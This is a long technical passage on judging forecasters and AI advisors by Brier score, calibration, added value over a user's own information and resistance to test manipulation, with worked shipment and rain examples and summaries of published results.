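For rain, Gemini had the better Brier score and Qwen the better calibration error. The gaps favour Gemini by 0.215 to 0.082, but the better choice depends on the user's threshold. The two curves cross near 50%, so someone who takes an umbrella at a 23% chance of rain would have done better with Qwen, and someone who cancels a picnic at 65% would have done better with Gemini. For Bitcoin, the two advisors were almost tied on both standard measures, but the gaps favour Gemini by 0.118 to 0.042.

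The models' forecasts were poor when taken at face value. An advisor that always gives 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of cases, and three of the four scores in the table are worse than that. In the rain forecasts, each model had an ECE of about 0.36. A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so calibration error made up at least 0.13 of each model's Brier score, or more than half. Gemini's larger gap may therefore show mainly that its numbers were less misleading at high thresholds, rather than that it was better at distinguishing wet days from dry ones. An evaluator who can recalibrate the models before users see them should recompute the gaps afterwards.

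Recalibration can do harm, however. Feng and colleagues applied six standard methods to each of the 40 combinations of model and event, fitting them on 45% of the cases and testing them on the rest. They measured the gap of the original forecasts over the recalibrated ones, which is the most any user could lose from the change. With *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same constant, this loss was above 0.05 in nearly half the combinations. With *histogram binning*, which groups similar forecasts and replaces each group with its observed frequency, it was above 0.05 in about 30%. *Scaling-binning*, which fits a smooth curve and then groups the results, did the least harm.

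Histogram binning and temperature scaling can fail for different reasons. Histogram binning merges forecasts, which is a garbling, so it can destroy information. Temperature scaling keeps different forecasts distinct, so it loses no information, and any harm must come from the new probabilities. It can only move all the forecasts towards 50% or all of them away from it, so it cannot correct a model that gives 60% for events that happen 30% of the time.

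Feng and colleagues also tried changing what each method minimises by adding a penalty for the gap. This reduced the harm from temperature scaling at every tolerance, helped Platt scaling at some, and made little difference to scaling-binning. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because they let its strength vary between events.

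## Choosing an advisor when the user already knows something

The rankings so far assume that the user has no other information about the case, but most users have some. A shipping manager, for instance, may hear which carriers are short of drivers. Such a user can do better with an advisor that another one dominates.

Suppose the firm's manager already has the data behind Strong's forecasts. The manager's own probability of lateness then always matches Strong's forecast of 10% or 90%, so Strong is worth nothing to this manager. Moderate may still be worth something, although Strong dominates it.

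### Added value

The *added value* of an advisor is the user's expected payoff with both sources, minus the expected payoff with the user's own source alone. Let $H$ be the user's own source, $A$ the advisor, and $R$ the expected payoff of someone who makes the best use of what they see. Then

$$\text{added value of }A \text{ to a user with } H \;=\; R(H,A)-R(H).$$

Added value is never negative, because someone who makes the best use of the advice can always ignore it.

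To calculate it for Moderate, we need to know how Moderate's errors relate to the manager's. Suppose these errors are independent, so that among late shipments Moderate is wrong equally often whether the manager is right or wrong, and likewise among punctual ones. Moderate forecasts a 70% chance of lateness for 70% of late shipments and 30% of punctual ones, so a forecast of 70% multiplies the odds of lateness by 7/3, and a forecast of 30% multiplies them by 3/7. When the manager's probability is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and Moderate's forecast moves them to 21 to 1 or about 3.9 to 1. The 90% becomes 95.5% (in 66% of these cases) or 79.4% (in the other 34%). By symmetry, 10% becomes 4.5% or 20.6%.

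At a threshold of 0.85, the manager alone sends a courier whenever their own probability is 90%, and earns $0.5\times0.05=0.025$ per shipment. With Moderate, the manager sends one only if Moderate also gives its higher forecast, and earns

$$0.5\times0.66\times(0.955-0.85)\approx0.035.$$

The added value is about 0.0095, or \$9.50 per shipment if a late shipment costs \$1,000. At a threshold of 0.5, Moderate adds nothing, because the user should use a courier at both 95.5% and 79.4% but not at 20.6% or 4.5%.

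The table shows each advisor's value to a user with no other information and its added value to this manager. For the table, we assume that Rare's errors are also independent of the manager's.

| Advisor | Alone, $t=0.5$ | Alone, $t=0.85$ | Added, $t=0.5$ | Added, $t=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0095 |
| Rare | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

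At a threshold of 0.5, Rare is the least valuable of the three advisors when used alone, but the only one worth having for this manager. At 0.85, the advisors rank Strong, Rare, Moderate when used alone, and the order reverses when they are added to the manager's own information. Used alone, Moderate and Rare tie on the Brier score, each with a resolution of 0.04, but on top of the manager's information Moderate adds 0.006 and Rare adds 0.014.

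At a threshold of 0.85, Moderate is worth more to the manager than to someone who knows nothing, because its forecasts alone are never high enough to act on. Economists call two sources *complements* in a decision when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* when they are worth less. Moderate and the manager's data are complements at 0.85 and substitutes at 0.5.

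Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* that the ratio of the value an AI adds to a user's own information to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. In their example of a high ratio, 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, with independent errors. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either source could be worthless alone. Two flags raise it to 83.1%, which could justify treatment and save lives.

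Their example of a low ratio is an AI that mostly summarises evidence the expert already has. In their model, the human and the AI each report the average of some noisy cues about an unknown quantity, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. If the human has 40 equally good cues, an AI that averages 40 cues, 30 of them shared, helps only as much as 5.7 new cues would. The AI has ten new cues, but the human sees only its average and can't separate the new cues from the shared ones. An AI with 20 cues, none of them shared, helps as much as 20 new cues, so it is the better assistant even though it is less accurate on its own.

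### Two experts who together know everything

DeGroot gives a more extreme example of complements. Two experts only give probabilities of 1/4 or 3/4, and their forecasts combine as follows.

| First expert | Second expert | Share of cases | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | Always |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 | Never |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | Never |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 | Always |

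Both experts are calibrated. The first gives 1/4 in 4/16 of cases, and the event happens in a quarter of those, or 1/16 of all cases. The first gives 3/4 in the other 12/16, and the event happens in three quarters of those, or 9/16 of all cases. The same holds for the second expert. Alone, either expert has a Brier score of 0.1875, compared with 0.234 for a constant forecast of the base rate. But the event happens exactly when the two agree, so anyone who hears both knows the outcome for certain.

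Refinement can't detect this, because it looks at each expert's forecasts separately. To tell whether a second forecaster is worth consulting, we need a condition on the two together, and DeGroot and Fienberg supply it. Forecaster $A$ makes forecaster $B$ *redundant* if and only if

$$P(\text{event}\mid A\text{ gives }x,\;B\text{ gives }y)=P(\text{event}\mid A\text{ gives }x)$$

for every pair of forecasts $x$ and $y$ that occurs. If $A$ is calibrated, the right-hand side is just $x$. The condition implies that $A$ dominates $B$, but $A$ can dominate $B$ without making it redundant. Strong dominates Moderate, yet with independent errors a shipment that Strong puts at 90% is late 95.5% or 79.4% of the time, depending on Moderate's forecast.

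Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, consider two experts, keep each one's record fixed, and ask which relationships between them make the pair most informative. Two advisors who each have Moderate's record can illustrate the results.

| How the two advisors' errors relate | How often they disagree | Lateness when both give 70% | Resolution of the pair |
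|---|---|---|---|
| They always make the same errors | 0% | 70% | 0.04 |
| Their errors are independent | 42% | 84% | 0.069 |
| They are never both wrong | 60% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Never both wrong on late shipments, always wrong together on punctual ones | 30% | 57% | 0.164 |

Cheng and Börgers prove that some relationship with more disagreement always dominates independence, so an independent second opinion is not the best kind to get. In the third row, more disagreement makes agreement conclusive. In the fourth, the advisors disagree less often, but disagreement is conclusive because it happens only when the shipment is late. A user can't freely choose how the advisors are related. The advisors' individual records are identical in all four rows, so an evaluator can't find out which row applies by testing them separately.

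### Combining two calibrated forecasts

The user gets the full added value only by combining the two sources in the best possible way. Averaging them can fall short, because an average of calibrated forecasts is often not calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg give the example of averaging a perfect forecaster's forecasts with those of one who always repeats the base rate. If the base rate is 50%, the average is always 25% or 75%, but the event never happens after a 25% forecast and always happens after a 75% forecast.

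Averaging Strong and Moderate, again with independent errors, gives forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The events actually happen 5%, 21%, 79% and 95% of the time, so every forecast is too close to 50%. The average has a Brier score of 0.113, worse than the 0.09 that Strong scores alone. The best way of combining the two forecasts would score 0.084.

The average is underconfident whenever the two calibrated advisors disagree. Let $a$ and $b$ be their forecasts for a case, $m$ the average and $y$ the outcome. Then

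$$(m-y)^2=\tfrac12(a-y)^2+\tfrac12(b-y)^2-\tfrac14(a-b)^2,$$

$$m(1-m)=\tfrac12a(1-a)+\tfrac12b(1-b)+\tfrac14(a-b)^2.$$

The first line is the average's actual score, and the second is its expected score if $m$ were the true probability. Because $a$ and $b$ are calibrated, the first two terms on the right have the same mean in both lines. The actual score is therefore better than the expected score by $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2]$ on average, which is 0.074 for Strong and Moderate. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves the same relation for a family of scores.

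Underconfidence can be useful if the original forecasts are too extreme. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites a finding by Hora that averages of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the forecasts themselves. Otherwise the average needs correcting. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) studies a correction that passes the average through a rising curve with two adjustable parameters. For Strong and Moderate, replacing each of the four averages with the event's true frequency at that average recovers all the information in their two forecasts. For DeGroot's experts, no rising curve can work, because the event is certain when the average is 25% or 75% and impossible when it is 50%.

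Multiplying the odds, as in the calculation for Moderate, has the opposite fault when errors are not independent. Suppose the manager with Strong's data also gets Strong's forecast and treats it as a second opinion. Multiplying the odds of two 90% signals would give 98.8%. At a threshold of 0.95, the manager would send couriers to shipments that are late only 90% of the time, and would lose 0.025 per shipment compared with having no advisor. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In their model, people who make it still gain from an AI with little overlap. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI harms them and only a sufficiently capable one helps. At high overlap, they would always do better either to decide alone or to leave the decision to the AI.

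A cleverer formula can't solve the problem in general. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning calibrated forecasts into a yes or a no will in some settings be less accurate than the least accurate forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster. DeGroot's experts are an example. Each is right 75% of the time when we round their forecasts to yes or no. If we average the forecasts first and count 50% as a yes, we are right only when both experts give 3/4, which is 56% of the time. Counting 50% as a no would fix this case, but it would fail in the same way if the experts were forecasting the opposite event.

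The theorem leaves one exception, which is a calibrated forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. It is always safe to follow because nothing that anyone else knows can change the answer. A user could therefore rely on their own judgment and let Rare overrule it in the 16% of cases where Rare is certain. This doesn't extend to a forecast of 95%, which may be far from the true frequency once we take the other forecast into account.

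### Advisors that are better whatever else the user knows

An evaluator who doesn't know what users already know might look for an advisor that is better in every case. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show in *Comparisons of Signals* that signal $A$ is at least as valuable as signal $B$, for all payoffs and all other information the user might have, exactly when every realisation of $A$ either reveals the outcome or tells the user what $B$ showed. They call this condition *reveal-or-refine*. *Dynamic Signals* (2024) extends it to information that arrives over several periods.

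An advisor that displays Moderate's forecast next to a weather warning meets the condition relative to Moderate. A perfect forecaster meets it relative to anyone. Strong does not meet it relative to Moderate, because Strong's 90% forecast does not determine what Moderate would have forecast. The manager who already has Strong's data, for example, would lose by swapping Moderate for Strong.

Cheng and Börgers describe the condition as significantly more demanding than Blackwell's, and few pairs of separately built advisors are likely to meet it. A vendor updating a product can meet it more easily. If the new version still shows the old version's forecast alongside its own, no user who makes good use of both can lose from the update. But some users may lose if the new forecast replaces the old one, even when the new advisor dominates the old.

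### Measuring what an AI adds to human judgment

In most cases, then, the evaluator has to measure added value for a particular kind of user. Separate track records, even long ones, are not enough for this. It takes *joint records*, which list the user's own judgment, the advisor's forecast and the outcome for the same cases. The user must record the judgment before seeing the forecast, or it will already contain some of the advisor's information.

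Guo and colleagues estimate added value from such records by fitting two models, one that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment alone and one that also uses the AI's forecast. They then pick the best action under each model's prediction and take the average difference in payoff. They recommend cross-validation, because a model with more inputs can appear better by fitting noise, and they advise checking both models' calibration. When the payoffs are unknown, the evaluator can repeat the calculation at every threshold. If one AI's added value is at least as high as another's at every threshold, it is at least as useful to every user with that kind of prior judgment.

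They tested the measure with 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the estimated added value was 4.6 percentage points of error for the first and 2.0 for the second.

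Each participant priced 12 houses alone and then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The first AI reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points on average and the second by 6.0, a much smaller difference than estimated. Both reductions exceed the estimated added value because the estimate measures improvement over the best use of people's guesses, not over the guesses themselves. The first AI's advantage came from one group, whose screens highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. In that group the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that the second AI reduced errors slightly more in the other groups, by about 6.3 points versus 5.9. The experiment therefore supports choosing an AI by its added value mainly when users can see what it adds.

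Guo and colleagues analyzed judgments of deepfake videos by 5,524 people. They estimated that an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, people's unaided answers about 15%, and the answers people gave after seeing the AI's predictions only about 30%. An AI can thus have a large added value that its users mostly fail to use.

A person can also add value to an AI when the AI makes the decision and the person may correct it. Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' chest X-ray reports added information to all five AI models they tested, and that all five models added information to the reports. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, ask whether such added information would change any decisions. They paired an X-ray classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions, for 25 combinations. Adding a radiologist's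 reading improved the logarithmic score by an average of 0.56 bits, a large gain.

The effect on decisions depended on the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the reading had some decision value in all 25 combinations, and it tended to improve decisions more in cases where it improved predictions more (average correlation 0.48). At a threshold of 83%, the reading improved no decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and classifier disagreed most, on average 97% had no estimated decision value. The classifier seldom gave probabilities near 83%, so a radiologist's opinion rarely moved a probability across the threshold. Moderate is worthless to the manager at a threshold of 0.5 for the same reason.

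The results call for some caution because the study used the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the "true" diagnosis, so part of what each reader added may have been knowledge of how radiologists tend to vote. The method is also sensitive to miscalibration. In simulations where the second source had predictive value but no decision value, shifting the combined forecast's log-odds by 1 made that source appear to have decision value in 23% to 40% of cases.

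### When joint records are missing

Outcomes are often the hardest part of a joint record to collect. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but can run only a few of them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) therefore studies a user who knows how the AI's predictions relate to their own, but not how well the AI predicts outcomes.

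In their model, where the user predicts a quantity and errors follow a normal distribution, some fixed use of the AI is guaranteed to help exactly when

$$\gamma<\delta\,(1-r^2).$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance the user thinks the AI might have with the truth, $\gamma$ is the highest covariance the AI's errors might have with the user's, and $r^2$ is the share of variation in the truth that the user's predictions explain. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, any positive $\delta$ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the condition becomes harder to meet as the user becomes more expert. A user whose predictions explain 80% of the variation needs $\gamma$ to be less than a fifth of $\delta$.

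Byun and Wilder then compared human and language-model errors on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that they were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Moderate's 0.0095 is based on the assumption that errors are independent, which is therefore probably optimistic when a language model advises a person.

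A user's own information may also change once an advisor is available. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who can pay for more information after hearing the advice. Suppose the firm has a threshold of 0.5 and can buy Strong's forecasts for \$110 per shipment. With no other advisor, it buys them because they are worth \$200. If it gets Moderate's forecasts for free, it already earns \$100 and Strong's would add only another \$100, so it stops buying Strong's. The firm is \$10 per shipment better off overall, but its courier decisions are now worth \$100 instead of \$200. An evaluator who assumed that the firm would keep buying Strong's forecasts would conclude that Moderate made no difference.

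## Which tests expose an advisor that knows nothing

Flat passes any test of overall calibration as long as it knows the base rate. An advisor that starts without knowing the base rate can eventually pass too. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who sees only past outcomes can become calibrated on any sequence of events, whatever produces it, by choosing some forecasts at random.

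### Calibration without knowledge

The advisor needs the randomness because an opponent who controls the outcomes could defeat any fixed rule. The opponent would run the rule in advance to learn the forecast, then make the shipment late if the forecast chance of lateness is below 50% and punctual otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 percentage points away from what happens. The opponent can't do this if the forecast depends on a coin toss they can't predict.

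The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) outlines a proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which chooses the outcomes. The forecaster may use only multiples of $1/k$, and the loss is the calibration error. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster could then work out the true probability of each outcome and report it to the nearest multiple of $1/k$. Over a long game, the forecasts would differ from the observed frequencies only because of rounding and a little chance variation. The forecaster can keep the expected loss this low against any announced strategy, so by the minimax theorem some randomised forecasting strategy keeps it as low when Nature announces nothing.

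That proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a construction that reduces to a simple rule for yes-or-no events. Suppose forecasts must be multiples of 10%. Before each shipment, the forecaster looks up how often past shipments with each forecast were late. If shipments with some forecast were late exactly as often as forecast, the forecaster gives that forecast again. Otherwise, some forecast must have been too low and the next one up too high, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

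Say that shipments forecast at 40% have been late 46% of the time, and those forecast at 50% have been late 48% of the time. The gaps are 6 points and 2 points, so the forecaster gives 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. A late shipment would widen the gap at 40% but narrow the gap at 50%, and a punctual one would do the reverse. With these probabilities the two effects nearly cancel on average, whichever happens. With 11 possible forecasts, the expected calibration error after $t$ shipments is at most

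$$0.0025+\frac{11\,(\ln t+1)}{t},$$

or about 0.004 after 100,000 shipments. The 0.0025 comes from the spacing of the forecasts, and a finer grid reduces it.

A vendor could add this rule to a product that has no information about shipments, and the product would pass a long enough calibration test. Passing is therefore no evidence of expertise, though failing is still informative because most forecasters are not trying to game the test. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's summary of ten-year forecasts about politics and markets. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but these came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and these came true 12% of the time.

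An evaluator can make the test harder by checking calibration on selected cases. Suppose shipments follow a repeating pattern of two punctual and two late. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered shipments. But after two punctual shipments in a row the next is always late, so a check on those cases exposes the forecaster. However, Foster and Vohra report a theorem that some forecasting scheme passes, in the long run and on every sequence, every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

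Such a scheme has some use, because it has to pick up any pattern in past outcomes that one of the checks would reveal. But it lacks information from outside the record, such as which carrier has the shipment. An evaluator who knows which carrier had each shipment can test for this by checking calibration separately for each carrier.

### Judging by the whole Brier score

Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively. Foster and Vohra's survey adds a forecaster who alternates between 90% and 10% on a similar sequence. This forecaster is miscalibrated but has a Brier score of only 0.01. A calibration test would reject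 this forecaster and accept the one who always gives 50%.

Unlike the calibration error, the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. If each shipment independently had a 50% chance of being late, no forecaster could expect to score below 0.25. A lower score requires sorting the cases into groups with different frequencies. Foster and Hart illustrate this with a climate where rain usually lasts exactly two days. After a dry day followed by a rainy one, the chance of rain the next day is 90%. After two rainy days, the chance of a dry day is 90%. A forecaster who notices this pattern can put these two kinds of days in separate groups, and the variance of the outcomes within each group is only 0.09.

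If an evaluator ignores calibration and measures only the sorting, an advisor can cheat by never repeating a forecast, giving 50.01%, 50.02% and so on. Each group would contain a single shipment, so outcomes would not vary within groups, and the measured resolution would be 0.25, the highest possible. The calibration error would also be about 0.25, because each forecast is about 50 points from the one outcome in its group. The Brier score would therefore stay at about 0.25, the same as Flat's, so the trick fails if the evaluator uses the whole score.

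### Calibeating

An expert who ran Foster and Vohra's procedure would have to ignore everything they knew. Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. This is easy in hindsight, since one can replace each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do almost as well in real time.

*Calibeating* another forecaster means achieving a Brier score at least as good as that forecaster's would be without its calibration error. The simplest method is to wait for the other forecast, look up the earlier cases with the same forecast, and report how often the event happened in them. The method would soon replace the exaggerated version of Moderate's 90% forecasts with something near 70%, and its 10% forecasts with something near 30%. The resulting Brier score would approach 0.21, compared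 with 0.25 for the exaggerated version.

To see what working in real time costs, take one group of cases that share a forecast. Let $y_i$ be the $i$-th outcome in the group and $m_i$ the average of the first $i$ outcomes. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-m_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(y_i-m_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the group's final average from the start. The right side is the total for someone who uses the running average, with the $i$-th term reduced by a fraction $1/i$. Each squared error is at most 1, so using the running average adds at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ to the total, and this sum is at most $\ln n+1$. For an advisor with two forecasts, the average extra squared error over 1,000 shipments is at most 0.016. This bound holds for any outcomes, even if an adversary chooses them together with the original forecasts.

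The method uses only the other advisor's sorting and requires no knowledge of shipments. A low Brier score is therefore evidence of an advisor's own expertise only if the advisor could not see its rivals' forecasts, so an evaluator looking for expertise should collect forecasts separately.

Foster and Hart extend the method to several forecasters by keeping a record for each combination of forecasts. In an addendum, they show that this gives a stronger guarantee than matching the best forecaster or the best weighted average of the forecasters. The difference is large for DeGroot's two experts, who each give a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4. Either expert alone has a Brier score of 0.1875, and the best weighted average of the two scores 0.164. But the event happens exactly when their forecasts agree, so a forecaster who kept a record for each of the four combinations would approach a score of 0.

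### Which guarantees hold for other scores

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart examine which of these guarantees still hold when the evaluator uses another bounded proper score. Calibration still holds, but the error can shrink more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the Brier calibration error. For example, if an advisor says 51% when the true frequency is 49%, its Brier calibration error is 0.0004, but a user who acts whenever the forecast is above 50% acts when they shouldn't and loses 0.01 per case.

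Calibeating under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating under other scores, as the ten-case example shows. The running-average method, however, works for every proper score that is *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the forecast changes the score by at most a proportional amount. The Brier and spherical scores are Lipschitz, but the loss of a user with a single threshold is not, because it jumps when the forecast crosses the threshold.

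That jump can make the method fail completely. Suppose shipments alternate between on time and late, starting with one on time, and the original advisor gives the same forecast every time. The running average of late shipments (starting from 50%) is then 50% before each on-time shipment and below 50% before each late one. A user who sends a courier whenever the average is 50% or above is wrong every time, while someone who always sent a courier would be wrong only half the time.

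A stronger property, *complete calibeating*, avoids this. It requires that whenever the original advisor gives $b$ and the new one gives $c$, the event happens with frequency $c$. This is DeGroot and Fienberg's condition for the new advisor to make the original redundant. A forecaster can achieve it, to any desired accuracy, by running a separate calibration procedure for each of the original advisor's forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that the new advisor then scores at least as well as the original under every bounded proper score, so a user with bounded payoffs loses nothing in the long run by ignoring the original.

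| Property under the Brier score | Carries over to Lipschitz proper scores? | Carries over to all bounded proper scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes | Yes |
| Calibeating in general | Not always | Not always |
| Calibeating by running averages | Yes | Not always |
| Complete calibeating | Yes | Yes |

These results don't cover the logarithmic score, because it is unbounded. The running-average method works for that score if the forecaster adds a small positive constant to each group's counts, which keeps the forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

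### Why a test of one expert can fail

Many other tests of experts have the same weakness as calibration. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem that Alvaro Sandroni published in 2003. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of cases and gives anyone who reports the true probabilities at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of passing, whatever process produces the outcomes. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can also secure at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of passing, on every sequence of outcomes. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that such a test has "essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert". Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys the many results of this type.

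If a test based on one shipment rejected a 50% forecast after either outcome, it would reject a true expert at least half the time when 50% was correct. The test must therefore accept 50% whatever happens, so an ignorant forecaster can pass by saying 50%. For longer tests, the proof again uses a game. If Nature chooses at random among several processes, the mixture is itself a process, and a forecaster who knew the mixture could pass by reporting it. A minimax argument then gives a randomised strategy that passes without knowledge of the mixture. Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among good tests is also a good test.

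Pomatto gives an example of such a strategy in *Testable forecasts* (2021). Suppose a forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark does. If the benchmark is Flat, it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten shipments the same probability. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible, and slightly raise the probability of each of the others. This forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

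The trick beats Flat by only a tiny margin, so one remedy is to require the forecaster to give the actual sequence at least 20 times the probability that Flat gives it. If lateness is a coin toss, this ratio averages 1 for any forecast, so no forecaster has more than a 5% chance of reaching 20. This does not contradict Sandroni's theorem, which assumes that the test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. When lateness is a coin toss, Flat is that forecaster, and the new test rejects it. Someone choosing an advisor can accept this because Flat is of no use to them.

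*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) makes a similar tradeoff. The tester starts with beliefs about the process, updates them as outcomes arrive, and compares the expert's forecasts with their own. Under the tester's initial beliefs, this test can separate informed from uninformed experts with high probability. But it rejects informed experts when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities without help.

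### Limiting what an expert may claim

An evaluator can also rule out some processes in advance and reject any forecast that doesn't fit the rest. Pomatto gives a general condition for when this works. Someone unsure which allowed process is the real one could average the processes' predictions. If some such average is very different from every allowed process, a reliable test exists. An expert passes this test by giving the actual outcomes a higher probability than the average does.

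Suppose, for example, that every shipment has the same independent chance of being late, but only a true expert knows that chance. Each allowed forecast is a fixed number, whereas the average over all possible chances starts near 50% and is updated as results come in. An expert who names the right number will eventually predict better than the average, and a guesser who names a number far from the truth will predict worse.

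Small changes in what the evaluator allows can make the test impossible again. A process is *exchangeable* if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. The averages just described are exchangeable, so if the evaluator allows all exchangeable processes, an uninformed forecaster is allowed to report one of these averages. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that with finite data, the uninformed forecaster can then pass any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes, provided an informed forecaster is likely to pass it. With unlimited data, there is a test that the uninformed forecaster cannot be sure of passing.

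In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) require the expert to give forecasts and also name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This test can expose an expert who knows nothing if the expert may propose only processes that can be learned from data, which include the standard ones in statistics. It would not work if the expert could propose any process.

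Other tests depend on what the advisor would have forecast if events had gone differently. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) shows that an advisor that knows nothing cannot pass some of these tests, but an evaluator can't use them on an advisor that reports only the probability of the next event.

A test can also exploit limits on what a forecaster can compute. According to the 2011 survey, Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test in which some sequences spell out a number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if it gives a low probability to a correct factorisation that then occurs. To be sure of passing without knowledge, it would have to factor large numbers, and there is no known efficient way to do that on ordinary computers.

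A test can pay advisors instead of passing or failing them, but this only partly works. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) considers experts who can acquire information after accepting a contract. In this setting, some contracts attract experts and deter charlatans who hold certain beliefs, but no contract that experts would accept deters all charlatans, whatever their beliefs.

### Testing advisors against one another

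Comparing experts removes the difficulty if at least one of them is informed. The test in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened and picks the expert with the higher product, who is also the one with the better total logarithmic score. If one expert knows the true process, the test identifies that expert with any desired reliability within a fixed time, unless the other expert's forecasts are also almost always close to the truth.

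The shipment example shows why a second expert makes such a difference. Suppose each shipment is randomly assigned a 10% or a 90% chance of being late, with equal probability. Flat's forecast of 50% is correct for someone who can't see the assignment, so a test of Flat alone gives no grounds for rejecting it. But Strong can see the assignment, and its forecasts are far more accurate than Flat's.

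*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses a different comparison, called *cross-calibration*, which checks how often the event occurs for each combination of the experts' forecasts. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same occasions, the frequency on those occasions cannot match both. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. A false expert tested alongside a true one fails for all but a small set of possible processes, where "small" is a topological term and does not mean improbable.

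Cross-calibration is too strict for choosing between useful but imperfect advisors. If Strong and Moderate make independent errors, Strong's 90% forecast is too low when Moderate gives 70% and too high when Moderate gives 30%. Strong therefore fails a sufficiently precise test, as does Moderate. To pass, an advisor's forecasts must already account for all the relevant information in its rivals' forecasts, which is the redundancy condition again.

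Comparing forecasters is a much weaker test when none of them is informed. Foster and Vohra's survey reports Olszewski and Sandroni's result that if a test always selects an expert who knows the truth, several ignorant forecasters can each pass it without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart avoid this with a stricter version of cross-calibration, which sometimes fails a true expert. Two ignorant forecasters who randomise independently cannot both pass this version, except on a small set of outcome sequences. But if they coordinate their random choices, as two copies of the same program with the same random seed would, they can act as one forecaster and both pass.

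### A constant, a rival or the truth

An evaluator can test whether an advisor distinguishes between cases by comparing its score with that of a constant forecast. The base rate of the test cases is a slightly unfair benchmark, because nobody knew it in advance. The running average of past outcomes is fairer, and by the bound for a single group, its Brier score is at most $(\ln t+1)/t$ worse than the base rate's, or 0.008 after 1,000 cases. An advisor that doesn't beat the running average by more than chance may know nothing, or it may not be reporting all it knows.

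Comparing an advisor with a rival shows which is more informative under the chosen score. If the evaluator also looks at combinations of their forecasts, the comparison shows whether one adds anything to the other. It cannot show that either is close to the best possible.

For that, the evaluator would need to know the best achievable score. Under the logarithmic score, this is the entropy of the true process, but as Foster and Vohra point out, a tester who knows nothing about the process does not know its entropy. Moderate's Brier score of 0.21 would be the best anyone could achieve if what Moderate cannot predict about lateness were pure chance. An evaluator with only Moderate's record could not rule this out until an advisor like Strong scored 0.09.

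## How many resolved cases it takes to see a difference

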